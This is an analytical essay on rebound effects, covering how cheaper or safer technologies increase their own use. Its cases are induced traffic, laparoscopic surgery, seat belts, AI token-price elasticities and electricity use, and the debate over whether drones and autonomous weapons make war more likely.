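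Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so a simple comparison of cities could not establish that highways cause more driving. Duranton and Turner instead used three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railway network of 1898, and the routes of explorers in the first half of the nineteenth century. These routes influenced where highways were built, but the people who mapped them did not know what traffic would be like in the 1980s. The study then compared cities by the amount of highway the old routes predicted.

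An old railway may also have affected a city's size and industries, and through them how much people drive today. Duranton and Turner adjusted for population and geography, among other things, but no adjustment can rule this out completely. The similar answers from three quite different maps make it less of a worry. Duranton and Turner found that the additional traffic came from residents who drove more, commercial vehicles and people who moved in, and that little of it came from other roads. It was therefore mostly induced demand, though the trips presumably had some value to the people who made them.

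An elasticity of traffic with respect to road length of one means that congestion returns to roughly where it was, because people keep adding trips until driving is about as slow as before. Exhaust emissions per kilometre then hardly change, and total emissions rise by about as much as traffic. This elasticity is not the same as a 100 per cent rebound in fuel.

### Gallbladder operations in Maryland

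In 1989, surgeons in the United States began to adopt keyhole surgery for removing gallbladders. It uses several small cuts instead of one long one, and patients recover sooner. The change lowered both the harm per operation and the burden on the patient.

Steiner and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland*, examined records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. The last row here multiplies the first two:

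| | Before keyhole surgery | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per 1,000 residents | 1.69 | 2.17 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Deaths per million residents | 14.2 | 12.2 |

(The earlier rate of operations is for 1987 to 1989, and the earlier death rate is for 1989 alone.)

Deaths per operation fell by a third, so operations would have had to rise by 50 per cent to cancel the gain. They rose by 28 per cent, which makes the rebound about 57 per cent and implies a 14 per cent fall in total deaths. Steiner and colleagues reported no significant change in total deaths and attributed this to the growth in operations. The two results are compatible because, in a state of about 4.8 million people, a 14 per cent fall would have taken Maryland from roughly 68 deaths a year to 58, and a difference of ten could easily be chance. Growth in operations clearly offset much of the benefit,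 but the data are too limited to establish whether it offset all of it.

A forecast that held use fixed would have been much too optimistic. After adjusting for differences between patients, Steiner and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 78 per cent lower with keyhole surgery than with open surgery. Someone who applied that figure to the old number of operations would have expected deaths to fall by more than three quarters. Besides using the wrong number of operations, they would have had the wrong mix, because surgeons kept using open surgery, especially for older patients and those with acute inflammation.

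*Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study of Connecticut, found almost the same growth in operations, 29 per cent, and no increase in surgical deaths. The similar increases in two states make it more likely that the new technique was responsible. Practice also made the operation safer in Connecticut, where technical complications occurred in 4.7 per cent of keyhole operations overall but in under 1 per cent once a surgeon had done 75. More use can therefore lower harm per use, which a test on a surgeon's first few patients would not reveal.

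The additional operations relieved many people of painful gallstones, and some of those patients would otherwise have needed a more dangerous emergency operation later. The death counts in the two studies are therefore not enough to judge whether the additional operations were a mistake.

### Seat belts and careless driving

Safety equipment may affect how people do something more than how often they do it. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with better protection take more risks because a crash is less likely to hurt them. He used earlier data to estimate how many road deaths there would have been without the American standards of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded dashboards and other equipment. He found that the actual total was about the same, with fewer deaths than expected among car occupants but more among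 pedestrians.

His conclusion depends heavily on the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used a better comparison. American states had introduced seat belt laws at different times, so the study could track how belt use and deaths changed after each law. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

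Peltzman's theory therefore fits the evidence on seat belts poorly. One plausible reason is that drivers rarely think about crashing, so protection in a crash doesn't much affect how they drive. People may respond more to a change they notice on every trip, such as an empty road.

### What carries over to AI

Energy rebound is usually below 100 per cent, but that doesn't show that total harm from AI will usually fall. The same arithmetic applies to the electricity AI uses, whereas most other harms from AI don't fall in proportion to cost. For small changes, the 26 per cent rebound in driving corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.26. If AI makes an act ten times cheaper and 20 per cent less harmful, the same elasticity implies that use rises by 82 per cent and total harm by 46 per cent. This calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence, since most of the energy models consider improvements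 of 10 per cent or less.

Rebound can also grow over time. CREDS lists a study of road freight that found a rebound of 10 per cent in the short term and 17 per cent in the long term, and a study of household efficiency that found 56 and 65 per cent. An AI trial that lasts a few months will probably miss some of the growth in use. Brockway and colleagues point out that rebound doesn't always grow, because lower demand for energy can make power companies invest less, which eventually raises prices and reduces rebound.

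Saturation varies even more from one activity to another. Each person has only one gallbladder, and some of Maryland's additional patients may have been putting off the old operation. If so, part of the increase would fade once surgeons had treated them. Scottish iron production had no such limit for decades. Official reviews and fraudulent messages are probably more like iron, because they can reach the same person repeatedly.

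Drivers and patients bear some of the risk from their own choices, unlike an official who orders benefit reviews. Studies of drivers and patients may therefore understate how readily such an official would order more reviews.

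## How use of AI responds to its price

The elasticities discussed so far come from driving, surgery and fuel. AI also has price data, because developers sell much of its use by a standard unit, the token. A token is a fragment of text, and a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words, according to the online guide Price of Thinking. A company whose software calls a model pays for the prompt tokens it sends and the completion tokens the model generates. It also pays for the reasoning tokens that some models produce as they work through a problem before answering.

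*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years. *Price of Thinking* cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of nine to several hundred a year, depending on the task.

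The thousandfold fall in price applies only to people content with 2023-level ability, and many customers saved far less. The average price customers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million completion tokens, apparently because they kept moving to better models. Newer reasoning models also use far more tokens on long jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. To work out how much cheaper an act has become, an assessor therefore has to price the whole task with the model people will actually use.

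### Two elasticities from one marketplace

Better models cost more and attract more customers, so simply comparing price and use would greatly understate the response to price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-source model. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and sell access to it, and some models have more than 20 hosts charging different prices. They related each host's daily tokens to its price, adjusting for the host's speed and maximum prompt length.

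The elasticity was 1.11 in the strictest version, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity. Given the margin of error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

This elasticity includes customers who moved to a cheaper host, which doesn't change total use. OpenRouter's software can switch hosts for them, partly based on price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, and they see little scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms may take months or years to decide what to use AI for. They called the estimate preliminary. The abstract of the 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, repeats the thousandfold fall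 in price but does not include the estimate.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenRouter's records, covering 100 trillion tokens, but found a much weaker response to price. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This comparison didn't adjust for quality, so it can't separate the effect of price from customers' preference for better models. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen, but customers used it about 9,000 times as much. When Demirer and colleagues adjusted for differences between models, their elasticity estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08.

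Aubakirova and colleagues saw signs that use responded strongly to price for a few models that were both cheap and capable, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. As the price per token fell, developers built these models into more products, sent longer prompts and made more attempts at each task. The study didn't test whether price was the cause.

Some published estimates of elasticity are higher, but not all of them are based on the behavior of real customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42 from a simulated market, so the figure depends on the simulation's assumptions.

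### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A large sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has three versions: Luna, the cheapest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, the most powerful. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Luna and Terra at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes these cuts to efficiency gains. Together, the sale and the cuts made Luna 90 per cent cheaper and Terra 60 per cent cheaper for the last 16 of the 19 days.

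OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the sale with the 19 days before it. The elasticities in the last column follow from those figures, if one allows for the three days at half price and assumes that elasticity is constant:

| Model | Discount from 30 July | Daily tokens during the sale | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.2 |
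| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | – |

These elasticities are almost certainly higher than the elasticity of total AI use, because customers could move work to Luna and Terra from other models. Luna's use grew almost 14-fold. If nine tenths of its additional tokens had previously run on rival models, then for every unit of work on Luna before the sale, another 11.5 units ran elsewhere and later moved to it. In total, this work would have grown by only 10 per cent, from 12.5 units to 13.8.

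It is hard to tell how much use shifted to Terra and Luna from other models. Their share of all tokens on the platform rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from other companies' models. But that calculation is based on shares, and a model's share can fall even as its use grows. In absolute terms, most rivals' use rose a little.

OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, so total use of the platform must have grown by about a tenth, similar to the growth in use of the undiscounted Sol. This doesn't settle the question either, because the two discounted models started out so small that they would have added only about 8 per cent to the total even if every additional token had been new use.

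The timing of the sale also complicates the comparison. All three models came out on 9 July, so the comparison period was mostly their first two and a half weeks, when customers were still trying them. Sol's modest growth suggests that this early experimentation was not the main reason for the jump, although people who choose the most powerful model may behave differently. Sol's use also jumped when it went on sale at half price on 17 August, which is better evidence that price mattered.

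Daily use of Terra and Luna was 38 per cent higher in the six days after their half-price offer ended than during the sale, even though their prices had doubled. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who used the models during the sale kept using them. A few firms that use a sale to build a product around a model can apparently outweigh everyone who leaves, and an elasticity calculated from the sale alone misses those firms.

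Stockpiling, a common problem in studies of shop discounts, is less of a worry here. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that customers can't store or resell tokens. They could still have brought forward work they had planned for the autumn.

### Flat spending and ten times the use

With an elasticity of one, a tenfold fall in price increases use tenfold and leaves total spending unchanged. Demirer and colleagues focus on spending because, in a competitive market, it tracks the resources that go into the product. But if a chat assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, ten times as many conversations produce ten times as much dangerous advice, an increase that would not show up in the developer's revenue.

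The price elasticity of AI use across the whole market is probably below one, but even at 0.5, harm per use would have to fall by over two thirds to offset the growth in use.

This calculation is less alarming for many uses, for two reasons. First, using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean more acts. Developers may respond to a lower price with longer prompts and more attempts, without making more decisions about people or sending more messages. Second, tokens are often a small part of what an act costs. Aubakirova and colleagues give the example of code that saves a programmer an hour, which is worth far more than the few dollars it costs to generate. The programmer would use the model anyway, and a further price cut will hardly change how often.

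### Energy per prompt and total electricity

Energy use depends directly on the amount of computing, and the same efficiency improvements lower both the energy and the price. Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt in its Gemini app fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It noted that the figure may change with new models and with how people use them.

Google's total electricity use, however, rose by 27 per cent in 2024 and 37 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the 2025 total at 43.6 terawatt-hours, about 3.5 times the 2019 level. Data centres used 42 terawatt-hours of that, more than double their 2022 use, according to S&P Global (2026).

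The 37 per cent rise in Google's electricity use can't be used to calculate a rebound for Gemini, because the company's data centres also run Search, YouTube and other companies' software, and train new models. Google said in its 2025 report, quoted by the blog Bioterra (2025), that its growing electricity needs "aren't solely driven by AI". If Gemini prompts had used all of this electricity, the 33-fold gain in efficiency and the 37 per cent rise would mean about 45 times as many prompts, a rebound of over 100 per cent.

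The median is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use, because it doesn't reflect how much the heaviest prompts use. For example, 100 prompts might each take 33 units of energy one year. The next year, 99 prompts might take 1 unit each, while one that starts a long job for an AI agent takes 5,000. The median would fall 33-fold, but total energy use would rise by 55 per cent, with no change in the number of prompts.

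Figures for the whole industry have the same gap. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of global electricity. Estimates of AI's share vary widely because companies publish little about individual workloads and researchers disagree about what to count as AI.

Although Google used more electricity in 2025, its operational emissions fell by 2 per cent, which the company credited to its purchases of clean energy, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*. Its total emissions still rose by 18 per cent, largely because of manufacturing chips and servers. An assessment of energy per prompt would have left out these manufacturing emissions, which were the fastest-growing part of the harm.

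### Whether efficiency will shrink AI's footprint

Cheaper computing lets developers train larger models and put AI into more products. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, reject the reasoning behind Patterson and colleagues' 2022 prediction that the carbon footprint of training models would "plateau, then shrink" as chips, software and data centres improved. They argue that it assumes people won't respond to the savings. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even as its chips became more efficient. Data centres' total power consumption also rose, even though they used a smaller share of it for cooling and other overheads.

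Luccioni and colleagues apply economists' categories of direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound to AI, and add effects on people's behaviour. People can be led to replace a working phone to get a new AI feature, such as Apple's, which ran only on its latest iPhones. AI also chooses advertisements that persuade people to buy more. Some indirect effects reduce emissions. Technology companies help finance new wind and solar farms by signing long-term contracts for renewable power, and four of them accounted for almost 30 per cent of such corporate contracts signed in 2020. Google found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by 3.4 per cent on average.

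Luccioni and colleagues' examples refute the idea that greater efficiency must reduce total energy use. They don't establish backfire, because something else, such as the success of ChatGPT, could have driven demand while chip sales and efficiency both rose. Luccioni and colleagues also discuss a precedent that counts against the more pessimistic forecasts. During the dot-com boom, analysts predicted a surge in computing's electricity use that never came, partly because data centres became more efficient than the analysts had allowed for.

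The indirect effects of AI may be larger than the direct effects of data centres. Walsh, in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, describes a scenario by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk in which AI makes the world economy 25 per cent bigger. Expected warming by 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, whereas AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C. The extra growth is an assumption, though, and no rebound figures yet exist for AI in buildings, industry and transport, so He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used figures from other technologies in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*.

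### Cheaper models or better ones

Much of the growth in AI use might have happened without any fall in price, because the models also got better. On OpenRouter in 2025, use grew enormously while the average price per token stayed about the same. Prices at the top of the market have risen. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million completion tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. If customers move to a model like that, a lower price per token can't be the reason.

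New releases offer some evidence on whether lower prices or better models add more use. Demirer and colleagues examined use in the 20 days before and after several launches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than its predecessor, and its use grew almost exactly as fast as the older model's fell, so customers were mostly upgrading. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but well short of the best models, and its launch increased total use while rival models lost little. This suggests that a cheap model attracts more new use in the first few weeks than a better one does. The evidence is thin because other events in those weeks may have affected use, and new abilities probably take longer to lead to new products.

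The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. A better model at the same price per token makes some existing tasks cheaper, because they take fewer attempts and less checking. It also makes possible other tasks that the old model could not do at any price.

Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks a month on an AI model. It would run 300 if that model became ten times cheaper, 250 if a better model arrived at the old price, and 1,000 if the better model were also ten times cheaper. Of the 900 additional tasks, the lower price alone accounts for 200 and the greater ability alone accounts for 150. The other 550 occur only when both change, and any division of them between price and ability is arbitrary.

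For a price cut on an existing model, such as Luna's, the assessor needs only the first of these forecasts. For a new model that is both cheaper and better, an assessor using a correctly measured price elasticity would predict 300 tasks instead of 1,000. The old model's harm per task may not apply to the new one either, especially for tasks the old model could not do.

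## The dispute over whether safer and cheaper weapons make war more likely

Money is rarely the main thing that stops a government from using force. A president considering bombing another country also has to weigh the risk that pilots will be killed or captured, and the risk of blame at home if the mission fails. Armed drones remove much of these risks because their pilots may sit thousands of miles from the target. Autonomous weapons could remove more. The US Department of Defense defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

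Defenders of these weapons mostly argue about harm per use, such as how many soldiers and civilians die in each operation, while critics mostly argue about the number of uses. Critics fear that the weapons lower the threshold for war, so that governments use armed force for weaker reasons.

### The case for each operation

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces have a duty not to expose their own people to avoidable risks, so it is wrong to send a pilot if a drone can do the job. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) describes this principle and says that Strawser and others also expect drones to make it easier to avoid harming civilians. A soldier under fire may have to shoot back before he knows who is there, but a drone's crew can wait because they risk losing only a machine. Commanders could therefore forbid them to fire whenever a shot might hit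 civilians.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than people do. Horowitz (2016) explains in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of rage or revenge, or make mistakes because they are exhausted. A robot doesn't get tired and presumably has no emotions. But a soldier might spare an enemy who seems about to surrender, while a robot would follow its orders and fire. Horowitz thought it hard to find convincing evidence either way, since such weapons generally did not exist yet.

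Both arguments compare how a machine and people would act on the same mission. They don't cover missions that nobody would have ordered if it had meant sending soldiers.

### The threshold objection

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that few things deter a government from war as much as the prospect of its soldiers coming home in body bags. The philosopher Peter Asaro adds that leaders of democracies often have to win over a divided public, and promising few casualties helps them do so. Robot soldiers could therefore help them start wars that voters would otherwise resist. The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a more basic problem in a 2002 essay on riskless war. He argued that soldiers are justified in killing each other because each threatens the other, so an army that faces no risk needs a different justification, more like that of a police force.

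John Kaag and Sarah Kreps call the problem a moral hazard, a term from insurance for the temptation to take more risks when somebody else bears the losses. In Walsh and Schulzke's summary of their argument, a president with drones can look strong on defence without having to answer for soldiers' deaths. Kaag and Kreps expect politicians to rely on drones more and more and feel less need for the public's permission.

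Two incidents in Bosnia in 1995 suggest how much political risk a drone removes. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, recall that when the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down, his six days hiding from enemy fighters and his rescue became a major media event. The loss of a Predator drone there that August attracted much less attention.

Someone can accept everything the defenders say about harm per use and still believe the threshold objection. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make what they consider an optimistic assumption that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and won't kill more civilians than conventional war does. They argue that even then, a rise in the number of conflicts can outweigh a fall in the deaths from each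 one. They expect strong countries to find it politically easier to invade weak ones, whose people may turn to terrorism because they can no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers. Between equals, they expect more small clashes, some of which could grow. They think better weapons would make the problem worse because such weapons could replace more soldiers.

Suppose a typical intervention kills 200 of the intervening country's soldiers and 1,000 other people. If machines replace the soldiers, it kills no soldiers and 900 others. Deaths per intervention fall by a quarter, from 1,200 to 900, so total deaths rise if the number of interventions grows by more than a third. Deaths among the people who live where the fighting takes place rise if it grows by just over 11 per cent. The deaths that voters at home care about most have fallen to zero. Nobody can measure the political damage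 an intervention does to a government precisely enough to calculate an elasticity from this example, but that damage has clearly fallen by much more than the harm to others. Total harm is most likely to rise under those conditions.

### Why cheaper force might not lead to war

Walsh and Schulzke start from a standard political science model in which two sides prefer a settlement to a war if it leaves both better off than fighting would. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each expects 50 minus 20, or 30, from fighting. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives the first state between 30 and 70.

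If drones cut the first state's cost to 5, it will refuse anything below 45. The range of acceptable settlements narrows from 40 points to 25, and a misjudgement by either side is more likely to leave them without a deal. But accurate weapons may also do more damage to the enemy. If they raise the second state's cost from 20 to 35, the range runs from 45 to 85, again 40 points wide. The first state can then demand more, but war need not be more likely.

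Drone strikes may also replace other acts. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, expect drones to make major wars rarer and small ones more common. Major wars can kill so many people that preventing one could outweigh the harm of many strikes. But strikes may also replace arrests, which would usually have done less harm. David Dunn describes governments killing suspected terrorists because this has become easier than arresting them.

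### Rules for starting a war

Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, has separate rules for starting a war and for fighting one. The rules for starting a war require, among other things, that its harm be proportionate to the good it will do and that it be a last resort. Critics of autonomous weapons have appealed to both requirements. One reply is that the threshold objection, which holds that such weapons make war more likely, is too imprecise to count against them under either requirement.

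A government normally applies the proportionality rule to the particular war it is considering. To use the rule against a type of weapon, a critic would have to add up the harm of all the later wars the weapon might encourage, including wars nobody can yet foresee, and there is no reliable way to do this. People on both sides of the debate also confuse a proportionate war with a precise weapon. Even a war fought with missiles that never miss can do far more harm than good. A leader who attacks before trying diplomacy breaks the last-resort rule whatever weapon he uses, so the leader is at fault. Because new weapons change what people regard as war, counts of wars before and after their arrival may not be comparable.

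Wars are hard to count because a year of occasional drone strikes could be one war, fifty wars or none. But an assessor can count deaths without deciding which war they belong to. The other points may well show that just war theory is the wrong way to judge these weapons, but they don't show that governments won't use force more often.

Heather Roff argued in 2015 that the proportionality rule does cover later effects, even for a country that is defending itself. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) explains the argument in detail. Roff takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka the principle that only benefits connected with the just cause count in a war's favour, whereas all foreseeable harms count against it. A foreseeable economic slump counts against a war, for example, even though an economic boom would not help to justify it. A defensive war with autonomous weapons might pass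 this test if the fighting ended after one round, but Roff thinks it fails once the defender counts what happens next. According to Roff, American drone strikes in Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen created hostility and helped terrorist groups to recruit, and autonomous weapons could do this to a greater degree. Other countries would also acquire these weapons, and war would become more likely as it became easier to wage.

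Phillips replies that any advantage in war, such as greater numbers or a better position, causes resentment on the weaker side. Wars between governments and armed groups are already so unequal that autonomous weapons might add little. If states did fight more often, Phillips would blame a lack of policy constraints rather than the weapons. Phillips also expects large democracies to supervise the weapons closely enough to prevent rash use.

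This confidence in supervision assumes much of what is in dispute. The critics worry that voters and legislators pay less attention to a war in which none of their own soldiers die. If governments reliably tried everything else first, they would not need the fear of casualties to hold them back. Roff's conclusion has a different weakness, since it depends on how large the later effects are. A general argument can show that these effects should be counted, but not that they outweigh the benefits of a particular defence.

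### Wars that casualties prevent

Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that safer weapons make war more likely. The United States could bomb the Bahamas or Barbados into surrender with almost no risk to its forces, but the political, economic and moral consequences are enough to deter it. Governments that ignore those consequences, such as Russia's, tend to ignore the deaths of their own soldiers too. Wood also thinks the objection would apply equally to body armour and field hospitals, which save soldiers' lives and which nobody wants to ban.

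The Bahamas example shows that safety for one's own soldiers is not enough to cause a war, but the United States has no reason to attack the Bahamas. The elasticity of use depends on disputes in which a government has some reason to attack and the danger to its soldiers holds it back. The comparison with body armour is better, though a drone removes the danger that armour only reduces. One can also predict that a weapon will increase the use of force without wanting to ban it. Horowitz notes that artillery and crewed aircraft once raised similar fears. That doesn't show the fears were wrong, because nobody knows how many wars there would have been without those weapons.

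Research on public opinion gives Wood some support. In work that Walsh and Schulzke cite, Christopher Gelpi and others found that Americans' support for a war depends more on whether they expect it to succeed than on casualties. If leaders also think mainly about national interests and the chance of winning, safer weapons would weaken only some of their reasons to avoid war. The weapons would then have a limited effect on how often leaders go to war, just as free fuel would not make most people spend many more hours driving.

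Wood's best example of a war worth fighting, however, suggests that casualties do limit the use of force. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered 500,000 to 800,000 civilians in about 100 days. The United States and the United Nations did not intervene, which Wood attributes to the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. Bill Clinton, then president, later said that intervention could have saved about 300,000 people. Wood argues that governments with autonomous weapons could carry out such interventions without facing the same political resistance. But if nineteen deaths were enough to keep the United States out of Rwanda, removing casualties would increase the use of force.

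Wood accepts that some wars would become more likely, but expects almost all of them to be humanitarian. That is true only if fear of casualties rarely prevents other kinds of attack, such as punitive raids or strikes on suspected militants. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the new uses would be, rather than whether use would grow. One intervention that saved 300,000 people would outweigh thousands of deadly strikes, but a strike on someone the police could have arrested might prevent no harm.

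Wood also proposes sending autonomous weapons to other countries as an alternative to joining their wars. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries supplied arms but not troops, for fear of escalation. Wood suggests they could also supply autonomous weapons, such as anti-tank missiles that find their own targets, because this would provoke Russia less than sending soldiers. Whether this would reduce harm depends on what the weapons replaced. If NATO would otherwise have sent troops, the weapons might have prevented a much larger war. But NATO had already decided against sending troops, so the weapons would mostly have replaced or added to ordinary arms.

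The historian Samuel Moyn makes a broader version of the threshold argument in *Humane* (2021). He argues that as the United States fought its war on terror less brutally, Americans turned from asking whether it should be fighting to asking whether it was fighting cleanly, and the war had no end in sight. But other things could have kept the war going, including the fear of terrorism. Walsh and Schulzke had already made a similar point about drones, suggesting that critics were blaming them for trends that the war on terror had caused, and that these trends might change if the military's objectives did. In their survey, people were more willing to support attacks on terrorists than other attacks, whether the United States used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops.

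### Surveys of the public and of officers

That survey, from early 2015, was an experiment with more than 3,000 Americans whom Walsh and Schulzke recruited online. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The story had 12 versions, each read by about 300 people, that combined three kinds of attack with four goals: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, and protecting a government from violent overthrow. The drone versions stated that no American military personnel would be at risk.

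People who read about drones expected the fewest American casualties. They also supported the attack more than people who read about ground troops, whatever the attack's goal. Drones had more support than crewed aircraft too, except for stopping mass killings, where crewed aircraft had more support for unclear reasons. But all these differences were small. On average, people's answers stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", and replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could decide which side has the majority when the public is closely divided, but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

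Walsh and Schulzke's 2018 book includes a more direct test of moral hazard. If drones make people careless about war, people should be more willing to approve a drone strike than another kind of attack when a peaceful solution is still available. But when Walsh and Schulzke varied the peaceful alternatives, they found about the same support for drone strikes, air strikes and ground attacks. People also didn't expect drones to be more successful than other weapons. The two studies suggest that drones make force somewhat more popular without making people indifferent to the alternatives.

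Military officers may respond more strongly. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges to imagine that a hostile state had begun to develop chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the factory. Different officers read that special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone would carry out the attack. In every version, there was a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American forces or aircraft, and a moderate chance that the mission would succeed. Lin-Greenberg put the same scenario to 303 members of the public. A further 1,609 people read a version with either a low or a high chance of success and said whether they approved:

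| | Ground forces | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who would launch the attack | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| Members of the public who would launch it | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Public approval, low chance of success | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Public approval, high chance of success | 53% | 61% | 77% |

The officers were about twice as likely to favour an attack with a drone as with a bomber. If real decisions followed the same pattern, a drone strike would have to do about half as much harm as a bomber strike to keep total harm the same. If drones replaced ground forces, harm per attack would have to fall by 87 per cent. These figures are very uncertain because the groups were small. Only 2 of 25 officers would have sent ground forces, and the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 28 per cent.

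A third of the officers who read about a drone mentioned the low risk to American forces, but more than a third would still not have launched the attack. Some doubted that a drone could destroy the factory, and others worried that a failed attack would provoke the use of the chemical weapons.

The smaller public sample showed no clear preference between the weapons. Lin-Greenberg suggests that these people may have cared so much about stopping chemical weapons that the method hardly mattered, or may not have known enough to judge the risks. In the larger sample, drones raised approval, but the chance of success mattered more. A drone attack that would probably fail had less support than a ground attack that would probably succeed. If officers are more sensitive than the public to the danger to their own forces, public surveys will underestimate how much drones affect the advice political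 leaders receive.

### Losing a drone in a wargame

Governments that send drones on more missions may still fight fewer wars if they react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

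*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this difference in a wargame, where players make decisions in an imaginary crisis. The 28 players all had military experience and worked in seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people on board.

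None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes on Katunia, but all three of the other teams did. Two of those three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. One officer whose team had lost a drone said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, a split this complete would happen by chance only about once in 35 times.

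The teams that lost drones proposed diplomatic protests and displays of force, and one threatened to retaliate if it lost another. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones will lead to more confrontations, but that each will be less likely to escalate. The effect on total harm depends on the size of both changes. Suppose crewed aircraft fly 10 risky missions a year along a rival's border, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a serious clash, which makes one clash every two years on average. If drones fly 30 such missions a year instead, clashes become rarer only if the chance per mission falls below about 1.7 per cent. The wargame suggests that the chance would fall, but seven games are too few to show by how much. In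 another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that a rival may also shoot down more drones if it expects no retaliation.

The result also covers only one way for a crisis to escalate. The players had lost an unarmed aircraft and decided how their own side would respond. When an armed drone kills people, the side that was attacked decides whether to retaliate, and it has little reason to respond more mildly just because the attacker risked no pilot.

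### From experiments to real decisions

Like uplift trials, these experiments can isolate the effect of a tool but can't show how often people would use it. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey judged a plan that someone else had drawn up. A government with drones might consider attacks that its staff would never have proposed with crewed bombers, and those attacks would not appear in the results. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much drones increase the use of force.

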